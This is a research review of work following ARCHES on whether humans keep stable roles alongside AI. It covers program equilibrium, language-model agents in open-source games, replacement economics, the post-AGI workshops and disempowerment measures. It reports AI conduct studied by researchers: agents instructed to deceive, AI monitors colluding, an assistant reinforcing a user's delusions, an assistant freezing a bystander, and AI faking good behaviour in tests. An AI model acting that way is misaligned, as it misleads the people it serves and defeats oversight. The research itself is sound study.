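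Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if the length limit on proofs is large enough. This seems circular, because each program needs a proof about the other, whose behaviour depends on finding a proof about the first. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the programs would reach the limit without finding a proof and defect.

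The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a proof system can show that if a statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. "Both programs will cooperate" is a statement of this kind, because a proof of it would cause each DUPOC to cooperate. In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. Construct a sentence, Ψ, which states: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate."
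2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The programs could then also prove that they will cooperate, by combining Ψ with the fact that it has a proof.
3. Programs that find such a proof do cooperate. So a proof of Ψ would lead to cooperation, which is exactly what Ψ states, and this reasoning proves Ψ.
4. Since Ψ now has a proof, what it promises follows, and both programs cooperate.

The original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs. Critch had published a version for proofs of limited length in 2019, and he and Krueger cited it in ARCHES as a reason to think Direction 29 was feasible. Programs that simply simulate each other can keep calling each other until they run out of memory, which is called a stack overflow. ARCHES said the "natural and actionable next step" was to build an equilibrium that avoided this failure and used a program model of a person as one of the players.

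Critch and colleagues applied the theory to institutions. They imagine two organizations, each with a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Their representatives inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a "cooperative affidavit" stating that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached as evidence. The affidavit is circular and enforces nothing, but in the right conditions it could become true by leading both organizations to cooperate, just as a proof of cooperation does for two DUPOCs.

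The same logic can also undermine cooperation. CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. If the limit on proof length is large enough, two CUPODs each find such a proof and defect. Two organizations that cooperate only because they don't understand each other could therefore stop cooperating when they become more open.

DUPOC rewards only cooperation that it can verify, which is its most troubling property for people. Critch and colleagues note that an opponent with tangled code would get no reward even if it was willing to cooperate, and a human mind is far harder to read than tangled code. They also prove a version of their result for programs that act partly at random. If each program can prove that the other will cooperate with a probability of at least 90%, both cooperate at least 80% of the time. This would help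 people, because a partner need not be perfectly predictable, but someone would still have to write the program that represents the person.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run their opponents' code instead of proving theorems about it. Such a program treats two opponents that act alike the same way, even if their code differs. These programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes if they share a source of randomness, but without one they can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs could. Simulation might be easier on people than proof, because a machine could treat a person fairly without reading their mind. But it would still need a good model of their behaviour that it could run, which is P again.

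### Can language models play these games?

Until recently, people had to write the programs in such games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could write them. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the strategies when their names were hidden, and for 84% when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string.

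Next, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and after each one the agents could read their opponent's last program and revise their own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code mostly in the first stage. After that, the agents adapted by studying how earlier stages had gone.

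The researchers then calculated which type would spread if successful types multiplied. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximizers displaced both. Transparency made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it, even when agents had perfect access to the other side's code, which few real firms would allow.

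Duclaux and colleagues relax that last assumption. In their theory, a program receives only a belief about what its opponent might be, such as a few candidates with a probability for each. In experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They also settled what happens when a DUPOC meets a CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open, and wrote the theory in a form a computer can check.

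Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a danger. Developers increasingly use AI systems to check one another, and systems that know each other well might collude instead. Critch and Krueger had similarly warned that research on Direction 29 might produce populations of AI systems that interact stably with one another but poorly with people.

None of this work appears to include a program that stands in for a person. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's players are all language models. Critch and colleagues point out that teachers' expectations of pupils and fears of a currency crisis can be self-fulfilling, but they do not model anyone's decisions. The newer theory would make it easier to write such a program than it was in 2020, because a machine has partial information about a human partner, and Duclaux and colleagues have found a way to represent partial information.

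### When does it pay to do without people?

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model replacement as a manager's choice between a person and an AI system. The manager adds to each option the expected cost of its mistakes, legal trouble and harm to the firm's reputation, then picks the cheaper one. Banerjee and Singh assume that greater skill raises the cost of AI no faster than it raises the cost of people. They also point out that developers pay for training once and can spread that cost over every task the system performs. The cost per task therefore falls as more firms adopt the system, so c in the worked example would shrink even without technical progress.

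In their model, some people still keep their roles. If AI is riskier than a person for some tasks and not for others, the cheapest organization uses both, even if no law requires it. These roles are stable in roughly the sense of Direction 29, but they last only as long as the difference in risk does. A more reliable AI system, or a law that relieved the system's owner of liability, could end them.

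AI could replace people gradually or all at once. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) derives conditions under which firms gradually reduce the human share of their staff as AI improves, and conditions under which an industry switches to AI as soon as it is cheaper. Unemployment might rise gradually at first and then jump, so a long period of slow change would not show that the remaining roles were safe.

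Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, which models trade between two people and an AI system. One person can buy a service worth 100 from the AI or one worth 5 from the other person. Buying from the AI brings a much larger immediate reward, but it also moves money out of human hands. Yang and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which the two people keep buying from each other.

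Suppose the AI never spends what it earns. If the first person buys from the AI, they get 100 once and have nothing left to spend. If they buy from the other person and the two pass the same money back and forth, the first person gets 5 every second round and reaches the same total after about 40 rounds, so a patient person would choose the human seller.

This equilibrium only works with very few people. When there are two, money that one spends on the other soon comes back. In an economy of millions, a shopper who buys from the AI gets the whole benefit and loses almost no future income, because the loss falls on strangers. Patience would no longer be enough to sustain the equilibrium, and people would need a rule or custom that most of them followed.

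Yang and colleagues also model a firm that needs senior staff, who do far more with AI than without it. In each period there is a 7% chance that the senior staff leave. The firm does best by hiring juniors before it needs them and having them work without AI, so that they learn. Trainees therefore have a secure role, but this depends on the model's assumption that only a trained person can take over a senior job.

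Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether humanity as a whole has a stable role. Several people have argued that humans will remain needed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, believes that people have a lasting advantage because people care about other people. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that because the supply of AI is limited, people may still have well-paid work even if AI is better at everything. Smith makes an exception if energy can be turned into more computing power, since it might then be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

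In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. In the simplest case the AI doesn't care about people and supports them only because it needs their work and institutions. Let x be the share that people need to be as well off as they were before AI, and assume that this is also enough to sustain their work. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without them. If it supports people, it works at full productivity with the remaining share, 1 − x. If it takes everything, it produces only θ. A bargain can leave both sides better off only if

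θ < 1 − x

If people need 30% of the resources, the bargain can last until the AI can produce 70% of its full output alone. This condition depends only on how much the AI still needs people, not on how powerful it is in other respects.

People might also keep some leverage by threatening to cause damage. Once the AI no longer needs them at all, they would have to be able to destroy more than 30% of what it could produce, and a given amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction as output grows. When they can no longer threaten enough damage, people stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Even this may not last, because versions of the AI that keep more for themselves may spread faster, and caring versions would then survive only while somebody reliably penalizes the others.

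Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent of people rather than deriving this from the model. AI might keep depending on people if new tasks for them keep appearing. The condition also shows only that a good bargain is possible. People might still get less, because bargaining guarantees each side no more than it would have if talks broke down, and a powerful AI could leave people with very little in that case.

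The model formalizes the worry about implicit alignment, for which Mohseni cites the 2025 paper. The model is also relevant to Direction 29, since it suggests that a role based on usefulness will fail once AI is independent enough. But it treats humanity as one party with one payoff, so it can't be used to identify a particular job that would be safe.

### The post-AGI workshops

Four of the 2025 paper's six authors went on to ask openly whether stable human roles exist. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organized a workshop on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria", held alongside ICML on 14 July 2025 (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*).

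The announcement *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* is worded very much like Direction 29. The workshop's organizers hoped to learn what roles people could play in a world transformed by AGI, and which good equilibria, "if any", are stable. They also asked whether aligning individual AI systems with individual people could be enough to solve global coordination problems, and whether harsh competition for resources must eliminate values that don't help anyone compete.

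The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up that last point in the opening talk. He asked whether anyone could compete with "locusts", agents that want only to copy themselves as fast as possible. According to Schaeffer's notes, he considered the reply that good agents can copy whatever strategy works for bad ones, and reasons this might fail. Values can themselves be a disadvantage if they rule out some of the strategies that work.

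Two other talks disagreed about how competition affects governments. In one, Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on how competition can push states to treat their own citizens worse. A state's institutions affect both its strength and its people's welfare, so rivalry may favour institutions that strengthen the state but are cruel to its people. Schaeffer wrote that he couldn't tell whether this was full of platitudes or clearly wrong.

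Liam Patell, of the research organization GovAI, replied with a model from evolutionary game theory. He argued that when only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which citizens keep their welfare. His talk seems to have come closest that day to a formal result about a stable good outcome. The model would matter most in a world dominated by the United States and China. But it concerns how states treat their citizens, who could be treated well even after machines had taken all their jobs.

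Other speakers proposed remedies instead of equilibria. Jacob Steinhardt, CEO of the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, wanted to fill the internet with examples of AI systems acting on good values, so future models would learn from them. Aviv Ovadya, of the AI & Democracy Foundation, discussed how to strengthen democratic institutions, for instance with AI delegates, which the 2025 paper had also recommended.

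In his *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, written the following month, Duvenaud concluded that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI. To him, the best plan still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* repeats his concern that the event would make it look as if experts were calmly handling the situation. He also wished that he and his colleagues had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones.

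The organizers scheduled a second meeting, on "post-AGI culture, economics, and governance", for 3 December 2025, alongside the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in San Diego. Planned speakers included Beren Millidge, whose argument about landed aristocrats the 2025 paper had used, and the economist Anton Korinek. A third meeting followed in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asks how political systems could adapt once they no longer need people, and whether any equilibrium preserves human values that are not competitive.

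Critch and Krueger, who wrote ARCHES, were both listed as speakers for the third workshop, but not on Direction 29. Critch's title was "Schelling Goodness" and Krueger's was "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI". Paul Christiano, who had argued with Critch about the production web in 2021, was due to describe "a typical, reasonably-good future". That title suggests that not everyone shared Duvenaud's pessimism.

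### Did anyone take up Direction 29?

Direction 29 combined the problem of people losing their roles to software with a tool, program equilibrium that includes a model of a person. Since 2020, researchers have mostly studied the problem and the tool separately.

The paper by Critch and colleagues shares an author and a method with ARCHES, but they do not cite ARCHES or consider whether a person could keep a role if software competed for it. The method also predates ARCHES. Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium in 2004, and Critch published his own theorem in 2019, so the paper is better described as a continuation of that earlier research. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who are interested in cooperation between AI agents, cite the paper but not ARCHES. Duclaux and colleagues also build on the paper, mainly to understand collusion.

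The models of replacement address the same problem as ARCHES but use different methods. Banerjee and Singh start from the economics of automation, and Yang and colleagues from reinforcement learning. Mohseni combines bargaining theory with the biology of species that depend on each other. A researcher could have arrived at any of these models without knowing about ARCHES, and none of them uses its unusual tool, which makes borrowing less likely.

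The workshops come closest to addressing this question. Their organizers asked which human roles would be stable, and they knew about ARCHES, which their own paper cites. The workshops share the concern behind Direction 29 but don't use its definition or method. Neither the first nor the third announcement mentions ARCHES or program equilibrium, and "equilibria" in them seems to mean any lasting state of society.

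Nobody appears to have passed the test of results. Passing would require a game with a human, a program that predicts the human well, and an AI system whose owner has no reason to change it. The game would also have to do more than check whether the player is human.

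## What research has followed the 2025 paper, and which ARCHES problems does it address?

Most of the measurements since the 2025 paper concern a single AI assistant and the one or two people closest to it. *Gradual Disempowerment* covered whole economies, cultures and states. At that scale, researchers have so far produced only definitions, an unfinished index and plans. None of this work appears to name Direction 27 or 29, though some of the plans come close to both.

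### What assistants do to their users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote it. The project's supervisors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the 2025 paper.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into thinking that economic needs matter more than wildlife. Or it might leave their beliefs and judgment unchanged but draft a public comment that misstates their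 position, which they then submit.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could have had one of these effects. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

The most common severe pattern was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude usually created this risk by agreeing too eagerly, for example with a user who believed that colleagues and government agents were stalking them, and rarely by making facts up. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. An assistant that had 100 million conversations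 a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if the rate were the same.

Users had clearly adopted a distorted belief in about one conversation in 2,100, and had clearly acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. Several had sent a romantic partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and then regretted it. These rates are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the assistant.

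The rates are also rough because Opus's ratings may be off by a level. They were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but that test counts it as a success when Opus rates a moderate conversation as severe. When a pattern is this rare, a few such errors can change its measured rate a good deal. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, as did about 5% of those on health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

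The researchers also examined more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different users had begun leaving ratings.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, but much less often when they showed regret for something they had done. A company that trained its assistant only on immediate approval might therefore encourage the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible responses during training, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not reduce disempowering answers or increase them much.

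### From a conversation to a society

These rates don't measure how much influence people have lost over society. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, a prisoner or a worker who has lost a job to AI can be empowered within their situation if they understand it and act on their own values. The researchers acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind of disempowerment they measured.

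Their figures don't measure enfeeblement in the ARCHES sense either, such as a decline in numeracy or attention span. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill only if it affects a person's ability to see the world accurately, judge it or act on their values. By this definition, someone who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars hasn't lost any power.

The researchers suggest one way the two kinds of disempowerment could connect. Before AI systems independently compete with people, people will probably compete with other people who use AI. If these human-AI teams are more efficient but express their human members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. The study offers little evidence for this, since it found the highest rates in personal conversations and very low rates in software work, where people use Claude most.

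*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests a second connection. Humanity has been resilient partly because people and institutions tend to fail in different ways. If millions of people consult the same few assistants, they may make the same mistakes at the same time. A study that rates each conversation separately can't detect this.

A person could also become dependent without holding any false beliefs. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI, and compares how well they could have met their original goals alone with how well they meet them while taking advice. As the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less through their own choices, even though their goals stay the same. This is closer to the loss of bargaining power in the 2025 paper, but the model still has only one person and one AI system.

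### When helping one person hampers another

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation called Disempower-Grid to study how an AI assistant that helps one person can leave others with less control. For example, a manager's assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, which pleases the manager but makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. The assistant isn't trying to harm them and may not even take them into account.

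They used a measure called empowerment, which captures how much a person's actions affect what happens next:

E = I(actions over the next H steps; state after H steps)

Here I is mutual information, or how much you learn about the result by knowing the person's actions. If a bystander chooses equally often among four moves that each lead to a different square, their empowerment over one step is 2 bits. It falls to 1.5 bits if boxes block two of the moves, and to zero if they block all four. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues calculated empowerment over three steps and added up the values over each run. They say that an assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's total is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

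Each simulation took place on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal square, and a new goal appeared when they reached it. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. They trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help them reach it, and neither aim included the bystander. The bystander lost empowerment in the following shares of layouts:

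| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Serves the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's aim mattered most when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. The researchers think the goal-serving assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to intervene.

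Other bystanders lost influence less dramatically. One assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and so stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

In half of the eight combinations, the bystander lost influence in fewer than half the layouts, so the results don't show that helping one person usually harms another. The comparison with a random assistant also makes some cases look worse than they are. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander by luck, so one that ignores the bystander can count as disempowering. The gap between 27% and 96% is better evidence, because the assistants faced the same layouts with the same abilities and differed only in their aims.

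The researchers also prove a condition under which a bystander must lose overall. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, added up over the run with later steps counting less. Let δ be the least that each such action costs the bystander, and ε the most the bystander can gain in other ways. The bystander loses if

η × δ > ε

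The layout alone doesn't determine the outcome, because an assistant may have many chances to help its user at someone else's expense and rarely take them.

The researchers also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, and tested it on 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so a company might not want to sell such an assistant.

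Disempower-Grid addresses part of the worry behind Direction 27, that an AI system serving one person will get in everyone else's way. But the assistant doesn't learn any shared terms, and the bystander can't complain, bargain or change strategy. Max Kleiman-Weiner worked on Disempower-Grid and co-wrote the study of language models in open-source games, which used the tool behind Direction 29, but the two studies don't combine their methods.

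### Attempts to measure a whole society

Deger Turan, a co-author of the 2025 paper who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, has been working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud described the project in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said the claims it would track were still vague because researchers must first define what it means for a group to want something and work out what would have happened otherwise. No finished index appears to have come out since.

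Figures on AI use are the easiest to collect, and the website *Tracking AI Influence* was set up to gather indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and other parts of society. But AI can become more influential without people losing power. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who have AI write all their code. They may have lost control of their work, or they may simply be getting more done.

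The post suggests several ways to tell the difference. Researchers could interview people who use AI, or check whether those people can predict what it will do. An artist who can realize a particular vision has more power than one who picks the best of whatever a machine produces. Researchers could also send human supervisors AI decisions that they ought to reject, and count how many they approve. That last test seems the most practical, because an organization could repeat it every year and compare the results. It would miss some failures, though. One reader pointed out that supervisors may notice a problem but not act on it, for instance because they fear legal liability.

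The same post identifies a weakness in the measure of empowerment that Disempower-Grid uses. If an AI gave someone a remote control for the universe without saying what the buttons do, that person's actions would have enormous effects, but they could not use the remote to get what they want.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the policy research institute RAND, provides the most developed method for measuring power in groups. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, to analyze decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to the smallest ones.

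In a five-member committee that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten smallest decisive coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. If they take three, none does, and people can no longer decide anything without an AI system's vote.

People can lose power in this model because fewer of them take part, because AI systems gain votes, or because AI systems choose which options people get to consider. The third is the easiest to overlook, since people might still hold all five seats. Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end point, at which a single smallest coalition decides everything. Interpreting that condition requires the other measures, because the coalition could be one machine, one dictator or, under a rule of unanimity, the entire population.

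They recommend that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as elections, warfare and critical infrastructure. They also want organizations to test whether they could return to human decision-making. People who approve whatever a machine recommends could easily satisfy a minimum, so it would work better alongside the test for supervisors. The model also suits a committee or a parliament better than a culture, where nobody votes.

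Anyone building an overall index would have to decide how to treat inequality among people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence as a value from 0 to 1, though only as conceptual shorthand. It doesn't specify how that influence is divided among people, so a country ruled by its president alone could receive the same score as a democracy.

A finished index would describe the present, and Duvenaud also wants better forecasts. With Alec Radford, who helped create the GPT language models, and a few others, he has been trying to train a model only on text written before about 1930. They would ask it how likely various headlines from 1940 were and compare its answers with what happened. If a method worked on the past, they could use it with a current model to predict the effects of different policies. They have had most difficulty keeping later information out of the training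 text. Even a method that works on the past may fail if society starts changing faster.

Researchers still have no agreed definition of gradual disempowerment to use in an index. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines the term, even for military AI alone. It also notes that one of the 2025 paper's priorities is finding the tipping points beyond which people could not recover their influence. Moon and Boudreaux's end point is a start on the theory, but none of these projects has located a tipping point in data.

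### Plans for aligning AI and institutions together

Critch's term "civilizational alignment" doesn't appear to have caught on as the name of a research agenda. Duvenaud used a similar phrase in his 2025 interview when he spoke of how to "align civilisation". Other researchers have used new names for much the same aim.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed of these plans. Its more than 30 authors include Duvenaud and Sydney Levine, who worked with Zhi-Xuan on contractualist alignment. They want to align AI systems, and at the same time the institutions around them, with what people value. Suppose someone joins a social network to make friends. The company counts daily users, advertisers count views and investors look at quarterly revenue. An AI system could serve the company perfectly while nobody checks whether the person is making friends.

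Their technical proposal is to give AI systems "thick models of value", which record what people care about and why. A ranking of someone's preferences can't distinguish a lasting value from an addiction. A written principle such as "be helpful" doesn't specify what a system should do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

They report no new experiment but describe an earlier one, in which a language model interviewed a representative sample of Americans about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants described what they would pay attention to when choosing, then judged which considerations were wiser in that situation. 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging evidence that people who disagree can accept a common procedure, but it doesn't show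 that a company would follow the result if doing so cost it money.

One part of the plan closely resembles Direction 27. Edelman and colleagues fear that AI systems taking over human roles, such as driving and remote work, will break the informal understandings that society depends on. They want systems that learn social norms and reason about them, using methods like those Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested in their orchard experiment.

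Another part of the plan is relevant to Direction 29. It cites Critch, Dennis and Russell's work on programs that read each other's code, but proposes that AI negotiators make commitments based on their values instead. This might suit people better than program equilibrium, since people can state their values but can't show anyone their source code. But Edelman and colleagues don't propose it for that purpose, and they don't settle how to catch a negotiator that lies about its values.

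Edelman and colleagues also suggest AI "market intermediaries" that would bargain for thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much they improved customers' lives. A fitness company might earn more when its members stayed healthy, whether or not they kept paying for memberships they didn't use. This could give consumers more power over companies, but only while consumers have money to spend. The alternative they mention, a higher tax on economic activity that doesn't benefit people, depends on a government that still wants to serve its citizens.

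Workshop Labs takes a different approach to keeping people economically relevant. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the Duvenaud interview, the project aims to have people create and own digital clones of their expertise. Such a clone would be much like P, the model of a person in Direction 29, except that an employer who used it in place of its owner would have to pay the owner. The income would last only until a general-purpose AI could do the same work for less.

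For government, Edelman and colleagues propose AI representatives that would use a model of citizens' values to negotiate quickly on their behalf, without polling them each time. This might let democracies keep up with fast-moving companies, but citizens would take part in decisions less often. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this reduced participation could become permanent. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to machines. People then lose the ability to make such decisions, and eventually they can no longer challenge the ones machines make.

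*Positive Alignment* (2026) emphasizes institutions more than models of value. It recommends adapting elections, courts and city councils to work with AI, while letting new institutions designed for AI compete with them. It also calls for trusted bodies to set the rules by which AI agents communicate, as existing consortia do for the web. ARCHES includes a similar body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, among its precedents.

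*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes controlling AI agents from the outside, through rules, monitoring and penalties, because a capable agent could fake good behaviour in tests. A companion study tried this in simulated markets and measured collusion and harm to consumers. The experiments involved several AI agents at once, as ARCHES had urged. But a market could serve consumers well and still have no jobs for them, so success in these simulations would not show that people could keep a role.

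### How the work fits the ARCHES categories

The studies with data come from the smallest settings, as a comparison of the work most closely connected to the 2025 paper shows.

| Work | People | AI systems | Type of result | Link to earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | One user per conversation | One assistant | Measurement | Cites the 2025 paper, not ARCHES |
| Yang, Cakmak and colleagues | A simulated user and bystander | One assistant | Simulation and theory | Cites the 2025 paper, not ARCHES |
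| Gradual Disempowerment Index | Many | Many | Planned measurement | Involves a co-author of the 2025 paper |
| Moon and Boudreaux | Many | Many | Theory and policy | Uses the term "gradual disempowerment" |
| *Policy myopia* | Many | Many | Theory | Cites the 2025 paper and Critch and Russell |
| Edelman and colleagues | Many | Many | Research agenda | Cites the 2025 paper and Critch, Dennis and Russell, not ARCHES |

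Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations, each an example of what ARCHES calls single/single delegation, in which one person delegates to one AI system. Even taken together, the conversations don't amount to a study of many people with many systems, because they don't affect one another in the data. Disempower-Grid is also single/single, since only the user delegates to the assistant, but it does measure the effect on someone else.

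The case of one person with many AI systems has also received little attention. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a programmer who can't keep track of all the agents working on the same code. The programmer could lose control of the project even if each agent were well aligned and no more capable than a human expert. In ARCHES, this would be a failure of comprehension in single/multi delegation. The speaker presents it as a problem to study, not as a research finding.

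Privacy explains part of the gap. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, and a study of institutions would need records from many organizations. But researchers can simulate many people and many AI systems without private data, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had already run simulations with up to six learning agents in 2024. If the bystander in Disempower-Grid also had an assistant, the simulation would include two people and two AI systems, the same number as when two self-driving cars meet in the test bed that ARCHES proposed for Direction 27.

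## Why did these directions draw little technical work between 2020 and 2024?

Most of the researchers who might have worked on Directions 27 and 29 thought that other problems mattered more, or that the answers would come from politics rather than computer science. Language models then gave them much else to study. The shortage of technical work is also smaller than it looks, because AI safety was a tiny field in 2020 and one kind of research on many AI systems did grow.

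### How little work was there?

In his November 2020 survey of research areas, Critch scored ten of them out of ten for how much new work would help with existential safety, and for how neglected they were. He called the scores entirely subjective. Half of them bear on the question here:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (teaching AI what people want) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
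| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability (making a model's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability (holding people responsible for what AI does) | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Accountability was the only one of the ten research areas that Critch classed as multi/multi, and he thought technical work on it had barely begun. He compared AI companies with drug companies, which need permission to develop a virus and must let outsiders audit their safety procedures. In 2020 an AI company could build something just as dangerous in a private laboratory without breaking any rule. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning low scores because he expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines. He thought the field would be popular by 2030 but no more concerned with society than before.

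Critch scored only topics that already had groups of people publishing on them, and Directions 27 and 29 themselves were not on his list. He also mentioned a paper by the computer scientist Tom Dietterich on what AI could learn from robust human institutions. It had eight citations, and Critch knew of little else on how whole institutions could stay robust.

A later count also shows little work. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put 39% under improving human feedback, 24% under interpretability and none under multi-agent safety, which covers risks from AI systems interacting with one another.

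That zero is too low. Delaney and colleagues searched titles for certain words and usually required the first author to work at the company, so they missed relevant work that they knew about. DeepMind had a game theory and multi-agent research team, and had helped build Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents behave in groups. The data had gaps in other areas too. Arthur Conmy, commenting on *IAPS*, a post by Stein-Perlman (2024) that linked to the study, estimated that the study had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers.

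The imbalance is similar but smaller in a wider count. Of the 2,328 AI safety papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, an automated classifier put 45 under multi-agent safety and 457 under training models to be aligned. The same classifier found only 105 safety papers of any kind at those conferences from 2020 to 2022. An even split across the 29 directions in ARCHES would have given each fewer than four, so two particular directions could easily have received none by chance, at least in the early years.

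By 2024 some researchers were working on related problems. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimates that 10 to 50 people worked on representing many people's values in AI, and names Deger Turan among them. It also describes a small project, involving Jan Kulveit, to model how parts relate to the wholes they belong to. One aim was to learn how to prevent human-friendly parts from being wiped out. Turan and Kulveit later co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

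### Cooperative AI was the exception

In December 2020, six months after ARCHES, Allan Dafoe and colleagues published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Delaney and colleagues describe it as the first agenda for a field that studies cooperation between AI systems, between AI and people, and between people with help from AI. The nonprofit Cooperative AI Foundation supports the research. By 2024 its board included Dafoe, then at Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, so some senior people at AI companies took more interest in the subject than their companies' papers suggest.

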